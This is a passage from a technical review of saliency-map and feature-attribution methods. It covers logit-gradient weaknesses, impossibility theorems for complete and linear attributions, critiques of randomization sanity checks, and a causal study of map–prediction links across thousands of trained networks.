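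Integrated Gradients has the same weakness when it explains a logit. For the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, its map is $(2,0)$ for the first model and $(2,5)$ for the second. Both maps satisfy completeness, because the first logit rises by 2 in the first model and by 7 in the second. When the method explains the probability instead, the map is about $(0.38, 0)$ for both models. The difference between the logit maps violates implementation invariance only if the probabilities count as the output, because the two models compute the same probabilities but different logits.

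Explaining probabilities removes this problem, and so does explaining the difference between the two logits, which is $2a$ in both models. But a difference requires a second class to compare with, and a probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others, which was the original reason for using logits. Probability gradients also shrink as the model becomes confident. At $a=5$, the first class has a probability of about 0.99995, and the slope with respect to $a$ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.00009. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about the gradient of the training loss, which is also unaffected by the shared function. For confident predictions, this gradient is so close to zero that noise from training can dominate it.

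Two models can also make almost the same predictions but have very different gradients, even after softmax. For example, adding the small, rapid ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,b)$ to a model's loss changes the loss by at most 0.001, but can change its slope with respect to $b$ by as much as 10. Agreement on only the predicted label constrains the gradients even less.

A logit gradient still depends on the model, since the logit function determines it entirely, but the proof shows that the probabilities don't determine this gradient. A map of logit gradients can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what the probabilities depend on. The proof shows only that networks with a large shared function exist. Ordinary training may never produce one as extreme as the example, but someone who wanted to mislead an auditor could build it on purpose.

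Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that real gradient maps often trace the object because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient shows how to make an image more typical of its class. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and moved this image model closer to the real data or further from it. Networks with closer image models gave cleaner gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret then took a standard network, blanked out the pixels that a gradient map ranked lowest, and measured the network's accuracy. Gradients from the networks with closer image models identified the dispensable pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a map describes the network under test, since a map from another network can score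 higher. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can.

### What a score says about the next change

When a bank's model refuses a loan, a positive saliency score for the applicant's income may not show that a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any method that is both complete and linear, inferring this from the score can be no better than guessing. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores as before, except that the baseline can now be a set of inputs, with their average output as the starting point. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different subsets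 of the others.

An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be $a=1$ and the baseline $a=0$, and compare two models. The first computes $a$ everywhere. The second computes $1.5a$ up to $a=0.8$ and $2-a$ from there on. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, a small increase in $a$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The gradient there differs accordingly, with a slope of 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

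The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. A model that outputs $a$ when $a$ is above 0.8, and 0.8 otherwise, behaves exactly like the model $a$ near the input. But its output at the baseline is 0.8, so its score is 0.2 instead of 1. Both constructions keep the function unchanged near the input and change it further away so that the output at the baseline gives the desired score. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features.

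Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a test. A user looks only at the scores and decides whether a model has some behaviour near the input, such as rising with income. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the behaviour, that the user detects it. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the contrasting behaviour, that the user correctly says it is absent. For every complete and linear method and every way of reading the scores,

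$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both pairs add up to 1, and no way of interpreting the scores can give a higher total.

The result requires that the feature can vary around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the region the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks easily satisfy this last condition, but linear models don't, and their scores do reveal their behaviour.

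*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as showing only that linear models can't capture very complex ones, and contrasts it with its own proof that attribution fails on simple functions of correlated features. The contrast seems overstated, since the argument above needed only a line with one bend. Correlated features do cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

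A more serious reservation is that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models with a misleading bend. The researchers try to answer this with a family of simple curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and claim that the sign of the score is wrong for at least a quarter of them. But their calculation treats the baseline's average value of $x$ as zero, which the stated conditions don't require. For $n=2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.9, which meets those conditions, the sign would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

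Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with trained networks are better evidence. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether its score predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people read maps by regions.

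The choice of baseline also affected how well Integrated Gradients performed, and users couldn't know in advance which baseline was right. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to unstated choices like this one. For example, a published study of clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with SHAP scores near zero had no effect on patients' survival, but the scores alone can't establish that.

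The theorem only limits what can be inferred from the scores. It doesn't show that they are independent of the prediction or the model function. Completeness ties the scores to the output by making them sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This causes the problem, because the baseline may be far from the input, whereas the loan applicant wants to know how the output changes close to her own input.

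Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a concrete task. To check whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray, for example, a developer can change the watermark's pixels many times and see whether the output changes. Their proof that this works assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Under that limit, a model that responds noticeably to one value of a feature must also respond to nearby values, so enough random tries will find the effect. They calculate that, for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model detect a 1 per cent change in output with a probability above 90 per cent and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

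## The view that the randomization tests mislead

The proofs explain why some maps respond weakly to a network's later layers, but the broader claim that a map does not depend on the model rests mainly on the randomization tests designed by Adebayo and colleagues. Critics of these tests agree that a map should depend on the model, but they point out that a trained and a randomized network can produce similar maps even when the maps do depend on the model. Both networks may respond to the same object, the randomization may leave much of the network's behaviour unchanged, or the similarity measure may miss a real change.

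### Tasks on which good maps look alike

An MNIST image shows a single digit on a black background. The digit is the only thing a trained classifier can use, so a good map of that classifier marks the digit. A random network may also react mainly to the digit, because the rest of the image is blank, and a good map of that network would then mark the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, conclude that a match between the two maps is no evidence against the saliency method. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object that the label names.

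They set out the argument as a causal diagram with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the choice $M$ between a trained and a random network, and the map $S$. The task determines both the images and what the trained network learns. The image and the network together determine the map. To find the effect of the network on the map of an image $x$, one should then average over all the tasks the image could belong to:

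$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random network. The original tests measured the difference only for ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, which isn't quite right. Headaches confound the painkiller comparison because they influence who takes the pill, whereas here the experimenter computes the map of the same image under both networks. But their argument doesn't depend on the term. A method that ignores the model would show no difference on any task, so a clear difference on a single task shows that the method doesn't ignore the model.

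They therefore built tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, a hollow circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy. For the same picture, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

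The third task used pairs of small photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the object from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs until it reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For a picture of an espresso beside a baboon, both methods then highlighted only the espresso. They highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network or to the same ResNet18 before fine-tuning.

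The results are good evidence that Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the model, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and give no similarity scores. But the results are also consistent with the proofs about the method, which allow its maps to depend on the convolutional layers while hardly depending on the class. Each network was trained on its own task, so its lower layers could have learned to filter out the object irrelevant to that task. A harder test would compare one network's maps for two classes that both appear in the picture.

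Yona and Greenfeld still hold that nobody should use a map for debugging or explanation if it is independent of the model. They worry that the randomization test is too weak to rule out such maps, since the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass a careful version of the test, which gives no reason to prefer either method.

### What randomization leaves in place

In cascading randomization, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a faithful map should therefore change only in part. The network can be written as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the layers above, which are randomized. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map must give that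 pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more alike.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives an activation of 5 from one unit below and 1 from another, and both weights are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. If the strong input makes a positive contribution, the weak one can exceed it only with a weight more than five times as large. The chance of this is about 6 per cent. In general, let every activation in a group $X_L$ be at least $K$ times as large as every activation in a group $X_S$. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most

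$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

With four weak inputs instead of one, the chance rises to 12 per cent. Binder and colleagues estimated the bound from the activations of three ImageNet networks on 1,000 images and found it low in practice. The theorem covers only a single unit, and it is relevant to the map only if the method gives higher scores to inputs that contribute more, as gradient times input and some versions of LRP do.

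For whole networks, they offered a demonstration on a few images. They kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized every layer above that, using five sets of random numbers. The LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish, a flagstick and a ball, and still showed a lake and some grass as irrelevant.

Some networks preserve even more because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34. The network's 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, and the LRP maps barely changed. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the network still behaved much as before.

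The ResNet result doesn't justify a map that stays nearly the same through the full cascade, because the first step of the cascade already makes the predictions worthless. The other two arguments explain why maps might partly resemble each other, but not why they would be nearly identical. The intact layers don't prevent a map from changing, either. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, but they still changed in the 2018 tests because random weights above the last convolutional layer change how much each activation grid counts and whether it counts for or against the class.

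### Why noisy maps score well

The similarity measures cause a separate problem. For each patch of the two maps, one factor of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in a patch before and after randomization, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant, small enough to ignore here. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, so that the factor is 0.8. Now add unrelated noise with a variance of 3 to each map. The covariance stays at 0.8 but the variances rise to 4, and the factor falls to 0.2. The method now seems far more sensitive to the weights, although only the noise has changed.

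Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance between two saliency maps isn't negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. They prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error. The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps the plain gradient and gradient times input most in the randomization tests, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad somewhat less.

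They think this partly explains why two kinds of test disagree. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under randomization. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies, replacing the patches chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the predicted probability much more than replacing those chosen by the three gradient methods. Zimmermann and Loho report that Guided Backpropagation at a well-chosen layer of VGG16 had a similar advantage over Integrated Gradients. This is weak support, because the same measure ranked a random map above occlusion maps, which score each region by the effect of covering it.

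The gradient, however, is the exact slope of the model function, so a gradient map is noisy because the function is rough. If the map changes after randomization, the function has changed. The objection is therefore strongest against using the amount of change to rank methods. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all, but in the 2023 conference version of their paper they warn against treating it as a primary criterion for selecting or discarding methods.

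### Signs, blank pixels and similarity scores

In the companion paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the original maps as the network's trained weights were randomized. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attribute this high correlation to the analysis ignoring the signs of the scores and including the blank pixels.

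Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of zero for any network, so they tie for last place in both maps. If eight out of ten pixels are black and the other two swap places in the ranking, the rank correlation is still about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the pixels that weren't black, using 50 images, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer, and it stayed there. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the digits by random numbers, so the remaining correlation came from the digit itself. When they kept the signs and used all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0. On the same task, the same method can therefore seem almost independent of the weights or highly sensitive to them, depending on the measure.

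The display matters in the same way. Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately, and parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from one to the other as they randomized more layers. Whole strokes had the same sign for the trained network, but this pattern broke up for the random networks. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero, as completeness requires when the score for the original label collapses. Viewers can't see this drop in the pictures, because each one is rescaled to the full range of brightness.

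Sundararajan and Taly examined one method on one dataset, and they don't claim its maps are trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues answered much of their objection in the later paper by reporting signed and absolute correlations side by side. But people mostly look at maps rather than correlations, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that how to display the scores is still unsolved.

Judging by eye doesn't settle the matter either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the 2018 test, although its map turned into something like the output of a noisy edge detector. *FedXCrop* calls a similar result a partial failure. Chaszczewicz notes that some measures in the 2018 tests distinguished between maps that looked very similar.

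Cosine similarity can hide an even larger change, as it did for the network in *qZACH-ViT* that produces its own maps. The network is a small vision transformer, which splits each image into 196 patches and combines information across them in attention layers. The paper also tested five other kinds of map before and after full randomization, using 28 images for each. Attention rollout traces the flow of information from the patches through the attention layers, and a second version also uses gradients. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. The last column gives the share of the top tenth of patches that stayed in the top tenth, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

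| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Only about two of the top 20 patches in the network's own map stayed at the top. If two unrelated maps had all-positive scores with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average, their cosine similarity would also be about 0.96, or $1/(1+0.2^2)$.

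The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine similarity, but it kept more of its top patches than any method except attention rollout. *qZACH-ViT* describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method by every measure, which the last two columns contradict. With only 28 images, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

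### Two attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an extended version of *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the test. They randomize the network from the bottom up or all at once, to avoid leaving trained features underneath random layers.

Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. It averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image, does the same for the randomized network, and computes the SSIM of the two averages. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this made the gradient-based maps look clearly less sensitive to the weights, while the scores of Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule barely changed.

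Noise had helped the gradient methods, as Binder and colleagues predicted, but it explains only a small part of the gap between methods. With averaging over noisy copies of the input, the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging also changes what the test measures, because it turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it misrepresents how the method performs in use.

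Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes their entropy,

$$\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is low when most scores fall into one bin and high when they are spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization, $(\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}})/\xi_{\text{trained}}$. For example, if a map of ten pixels has eight in one bin and two in another, its entropy is 0.50. If randomization spreads them over four bins as 3, 3, 2 and 2, the entropy rises to 1.37 and the result is 1.73. Hedström and colleagues expect a large rise for a faithful method, because a random network's output is itself less informative.

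By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If randomization only shuffled a map's pixels, the map would be unrecognisable, but the measure would still be zero. A map can also gain entropy while tracing the same object. Guided Backpropagation may do this, since random weights bring back the background that a trained network filters out.

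Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Even after full randomization, no method's maps became as disordered as noise, and no method ranked first in every setting. In some settings, a purely random map, which should have come last, ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP.

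They also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test's results should stay stable when the image or the weights change slightly, and should differ when they change a lot. They scored this from 0 to 1 for 16 combinations of network, dataset and saliency methods. The original test averaged 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. In every combination, one of the new versions scored highest, but often by less than the variation between runs.

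### Which verdicts hold

All ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule, changed at least somewhat under full randomization, so none of them fails every version of the test. Sixt and colleagues' narrower finding, that these two methods respond very little to a network's last layers, still stands. Neither full randomization nor Yona and Greenfeld's tasks contradict it, because in both cases the networks being compared also differ in their lower layers.

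| Method | With random weights in the top layers | Where the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Passes on two-object tasks; ranks above the gradient on entropy |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat under full randomization |
| Integrated Gradients | Keeps the outline but loses the signs | Fails on absolute scores over all pixels; passes on signed scores |
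| Gradient | Changes | Looks less sensitive once averaging removes the noise |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Sometimes ranks below a random map on entropy |

A method's test result can also depend on the network and the task. Binder and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Narine Kokhlikyan and others, which found that the same method can perform very differently when both vary. SplitLRP failed the 2026 test, but that test randomized only the top layers of one network, so it doesn't show whether SplitLRP would also fail with the whole network randomized.

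## A causal measurement across 30,000 trained models

Randomization tests make an extreme comparison between a trained network and one with random weights, which nobody relies on. A map could differ between those two networks yet fail to reflect the difference between two trained networks that make different predictions. Karimi and colleagues compared only trained networks, and asked whether the training choices that change a network's predictions a lot also change its maps a lot.

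### Why they changed the training settings

A network's weights and input image determine its prediction, so we can't run the simplest experiment, which would assign predictions at random, as a drug trial assigns treatments, and then look at the saliency maps. Changing the prediction requires changing the weights or the image, and either change can alter the map even if the prediction has no effect on it. Checking whether predictions and maps vary together across many networks wouldn't solve this, because the weights and the image affect both.

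Karimi and colleagues therefore intervened on the hyperparameters. In their causal graph, the hyperparameters and training data determine the weights, the weights and image determine the prediction, and the weights, image and prediction determine the map. A higher learning rate might affect the map indirectly, by changing the predicted class from "dog" to "cat" so that the map now explains "cat". Or it might affect the map directly, if the predicted class stays "dog" but the new weights give the dog score a different gradient.

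Hyperparameters suit this purpose because nothing else in the graph affects them, so an experimenter can choose them at random. Each choice also produces a network that an engineer might have trained, unlike the partly randomized networks in the cascade.

### Measuring how much a map changes

Let $Y_h(x)$ be the prediction for image $x$ by a network trained with the hyperparameter value $h$. The effect of choosing $h$ instead of $h'$ is the difference

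$$Y_h(x)-Y_{h'}(x)$$

If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when trained with one optimizer and 0.6 when trained with another, the effect of the choice of optimizer on that probability is 0.3. But the full prediction is a list of probabilities, and a saliency map has hundreds of scores. The differences between two lists of probabilities always average to zero, because each list sums to 1.

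Karimi and colleagues used a kernel instead, a function $k(u,v)$ that measures how similar two lists are. Any kernel defines a squared distance:

$$\lVert\phi(Y_h)-\phi(Y_{h'})\rVert^2=k(Y_h,Y_h)+k(Y_{h'},Y_{h'})-2\,k(Y_h,Y_{h'})$$

Here $\phi$ maps each list to a point in an abstract space, and the formula gives the distance between two such points without computing $\phi$. A common choice of kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(u,v)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 when the lists $u$ and $v$ are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

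Suppose two networks output the two-class probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, with $\gamma=1$. The entries differ by 0.3 and −0.3, so their squared differences add up to 0.18, and the kernel value is $e^{-0.18}\approx 0.835$. The squared distance is $1+1-2\times 0.835\approx 0.33$. If the second network had reversed the prediction to $(0.1, 0.9)$, the squared distance would have been about 1.44. With this kernel, it cannot exceed 2.

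The same formula works for maps if $E_h(x)$, the map from the network trained with $h$, replaces $Y_h(x)$, but $\gamma$ must suit the size of the map. With $\gamma=1$, two maps of 1,024 pixels that differ by 0.1 everywhere have a squared distance of more than 1.999, and maps that differ by twice as much are hardly any further apart. A badly chosen kernel would make every change in the maps look equally large.

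Each hyperparameter change has an effect on the prediction and on the map, and one can correlate the two effects across changes. Suppose three changes move the prediction by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If they move the map by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the correlation is 1. If they move it by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.

This is a stricter test of a method than the randomization test. A random-number generator seeded with the network's weights passes the randomization test, but its output changes just as much after a small change to the weights as after a large one. The size of the change in its output would therefore have almost no correlation with the effect on the prediction.

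### Where the networks came from

The networks came from an earlier study, *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether a network's accuracy could be predicted from its weights alone. For each of four datasets, the researchers drew 30,000 combinations of hyperparameters and trained one network per combination, about 120,000 in all. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion MNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street).

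All the networks have the same small architecture. It has three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, a step that averages the output of each filter in the third layer over the whole image, and a final layer that turns the 16 averages into ten class scores. The convolutional layers have 160, 2,320 and 2,320 parameters and the final layer has 170, for a total of 4,970.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
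|---|---|
| Optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) | SGD, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate (the size of each update) | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Activation function | ReLU or hyperbolic tangent |
| Dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training) | 0 to 0.7 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.00000001 to 0.01 |
| Distribution of the starting weights | five types, with variance from 0.001 to 0.5 |
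| Share of the training data used | 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent |

Unterthiner and colleagues drew each setting independently of the others. Networks trained with Adam should therefore resemble networks trained with SGD, on average, in everything except the optimizer. This makes the collection a kind of randomized trial, with the optimizer as the treatment.

Karimi and colleagues computed maps for these networks with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They sorted each dataset's networks into eight groups by accuracy. The most accurate group contains the top 1 per cent, or about 300 networks.

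### A perfect explanation and a broken one

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing what a good explanation would score. Karimi and colleagues therefore used Identity, their artificial explanation that equals the prediction, as the ideal case.

To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, they permuted the predictions, so that a prediction was no longer paired with the computation that had produced it. They then recomputed the maps to explain the permuted predictions. A hyperparameter can still affect such a map through the weights, but not through the original prediction, so the remaining effect is the direct one. If permuting the predictions makes little difference to the effect, then little of it passed through them.

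Many of the permuted maps explain a class to which the network gave a low probability, whereas people normally ask for a map of the predicted class. Training choices may affect gradients for an implausible class differently, and the comparison counts any such difference as an effect of the broken link.

### What they found

Changing the optimizer, the starting weights or another hyperparameter had broadly similar effects on the predictions and maps, so no single hyperparameter is responsible for the results.

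For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between effects on the prediction and effects on the map rose with accuracy but peaked near 0.5. If we read this as a linear correlation, changes in predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in map changes. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did worse.

The comparison with Identity was less favourable to the better networks. Karimi and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that the relationship is far from ideal and that the gap only increases in higher-performing models. They consider this important because those are the models people are likely to deploy. The link between the map and the prediction weakened again in the top 1 per cent.

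The result for Grad-CAM is surprising, because it was one of only two methods that fully passed the 2018 randomization tests. Its maps clearly respond to the weights, so the poor result must mean that this response doesn't closely match the change in the prediction. SmoothGrad's poor result is easier to explain, because its maps describe a blurred version of the model function, while the prediction is the value of the original function at the clean image.

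### How rising correlations fit a widening gap

These findings seem to conflict. If both effects are measured with the same kernel, Identity has a correlation of exactly 1 in every group, because its effects are the prediction's own effects. A map whose correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has then moved closer to Identity. The widening gap must therefore reflect something other than this correlation, and it is consistent with what the permutation measures, which is how much of the change in the map passes through the prediction.

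The share of the map's change that passes through the prediction can fall even as the size of the map's change follows the size of the prediction's change more closely. Suppose a typical change of hyperparameter moves the map by 1 unit among poor networks, 0.4 of which passes through the prediction, and by 2 units among good networks, 0.5 of which does. The share is then 40 per cent among poor networks and 25 per cent among good ones. The sizes of the two changes may still match more closely among good networks, because both changes come from the same change in the weights.

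Agreement between good networks would produce such a fall even if the maps were perfectly good. A gradient formula uses only the class from the prediction, so when two networks predict the same class, the predicted class can't account for any difference between their gradient maps. Two networks that are each right on 99 per cent of images must give the same answer on at least 98 per cent of them, whereas two that are right on 55 per cent need only agree on 10 per cent. As accuracy rises, the predicted class can therefore account for less of the difference between maps, and it can account for the least in the top 1 per cent. Identity is not affected in this way, because it copies whatever the prediction is. Whether a large direct effect is a fault depends on what a map is supposed to explain.

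The wording of the summaries adds to the confusion. Karimi and colleagues posted the first version in December 2022 and the final one in May 2023. The abstract for a NeurIPS workshop later that year still includes the first version's claim that the prediction's "relative direct influence" on the map follows an odd pattern, in which it is higher in the lowest-performing models than in middling ones and then decreases in the best. "Direct" refers to the arrow from the prediction to the map, which is also the last step of the hyperparameters' indirect effect.

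Both abstracts therefore report that the prediction has relatively little influence on the map in the best networks. But the published abstract omits the high influence among the lowest-performing models, and a reader of that abstract alone would expect the influence to decline steadily from the worst models to the best.

### What grouping by accuracy does

Sorting the networks by accuracy undoes some of the benefit of drawing the hyperparameters at random. Suppose the optimizer and the learning rate are each equally likely to be good or bad, and a network reaches high accuracy if both are good, reaches middling accuracy if only one is, and fails if neither is. The two settings are unrelated across the whole collection. But in the middle group, every network with a good optimizer has a bad learning rate and vice versa, so comparing optimizers within that group also compares learning rates.

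Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and Karimi and colleagues discuss it in an appendix. The conditions for it are present in these networks. Unterthiner and colleagues found that the hyperparameters together explained 92 to 94 per cent of the variance in accuracy, while the learning rate alone explained less than 4 per cent. Accuracy depends on combinations of settings, so holding it nearly constant makes the settings correlated with one another.

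This is only a limited problem for the correlation. If a change of optimizer is really a change of optimizer and learning rate together, it still affects both the prediction and the map, and we can still compare the sizes of those effects. It is a bigger problem for the finding that all kinds of hyperparameter have similar effects. On CIFAR-10, Unterthiner and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD performed much worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. Comparing only networks of similar accuracy excludes most of that difference from the measurement.

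Grouping networks by accuracy also distorts the split between direct and indirect effects, because accuracy is computed from the predictions. Networks in the same group make a similar number of mistakes, so their predictions differ less than those of networks drawn from the whole collection. A hyperparameter's indirect effect, which acts through the prediction, comes partly from making the network more or less accurate, and the grouping excludes that part.

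Grouping the networks still makes sense, because an average over all of them would partly describe networks that had learned nothing. In three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10 per cent, which a network can get by guessing or by always giving the same answer.

### When predictions hardly vary

A correlation also depends on how much the two quantities vary. Suppose the effect on the map equals the effect on the prediction plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1. If the effects on the prediction also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.71. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.45, even though the map depends on the prediction in the same way.

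Something similar probably happens among the most accurate networks. On an easy dataset such as MNIST, the best networks give nearly the same answers, so changing a hyperparameter seldom changes the prediction much, and other sources of variation account for more of the change in the map. This alone could explain the drop in the top 1 per cent, a group that is also small and selected for being alike.

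Predictions may also vary little among the worst networks, since a network that has collapsed to a constant output predicts nearly the same thing for every image. So even if the link between map and prediction were the same in every network, we would expect correlations to be low among the worst networks, higher among better ones, and lower again among the very best. The link may still differ between groups. A better comparison would report how much the predictions vary in each group and correct for it, or use sets of images on which the predictions vary equally.

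### Discarded negative scores

Karimi and colleagues set negative scores to zero before they compared the maps. This matters most for Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline only if the negative ones are included. For example, the maps $(3,-1)$ and $(3,-5)$ correspond to outputs that rose by 2 and fell by 2, respectively, but both maps become $(3,0)$.

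Grad-CAM drops negative values as part of its own formula, and in this architecture we can work out exactly what is lost. The last convolutional layer feeds an average over the image and then the final layer, so the class score is

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

where $w_k^c$ is the final layer's weight for filter $k$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Grad-CAM gives filter $k$ the weight $w_k^c/Z$. Before the negative part is removed, the values in the map therefore add up to

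$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z}A^k_{ij}=S_c-b_c$$

which is the class score apart from the constant. If the grid had two cells with values 4 and −1, the score would be 3 above the constant, and with 4 and −3 it would be 1 above it. After the negative values are removed, both maps are $(4,0)$.

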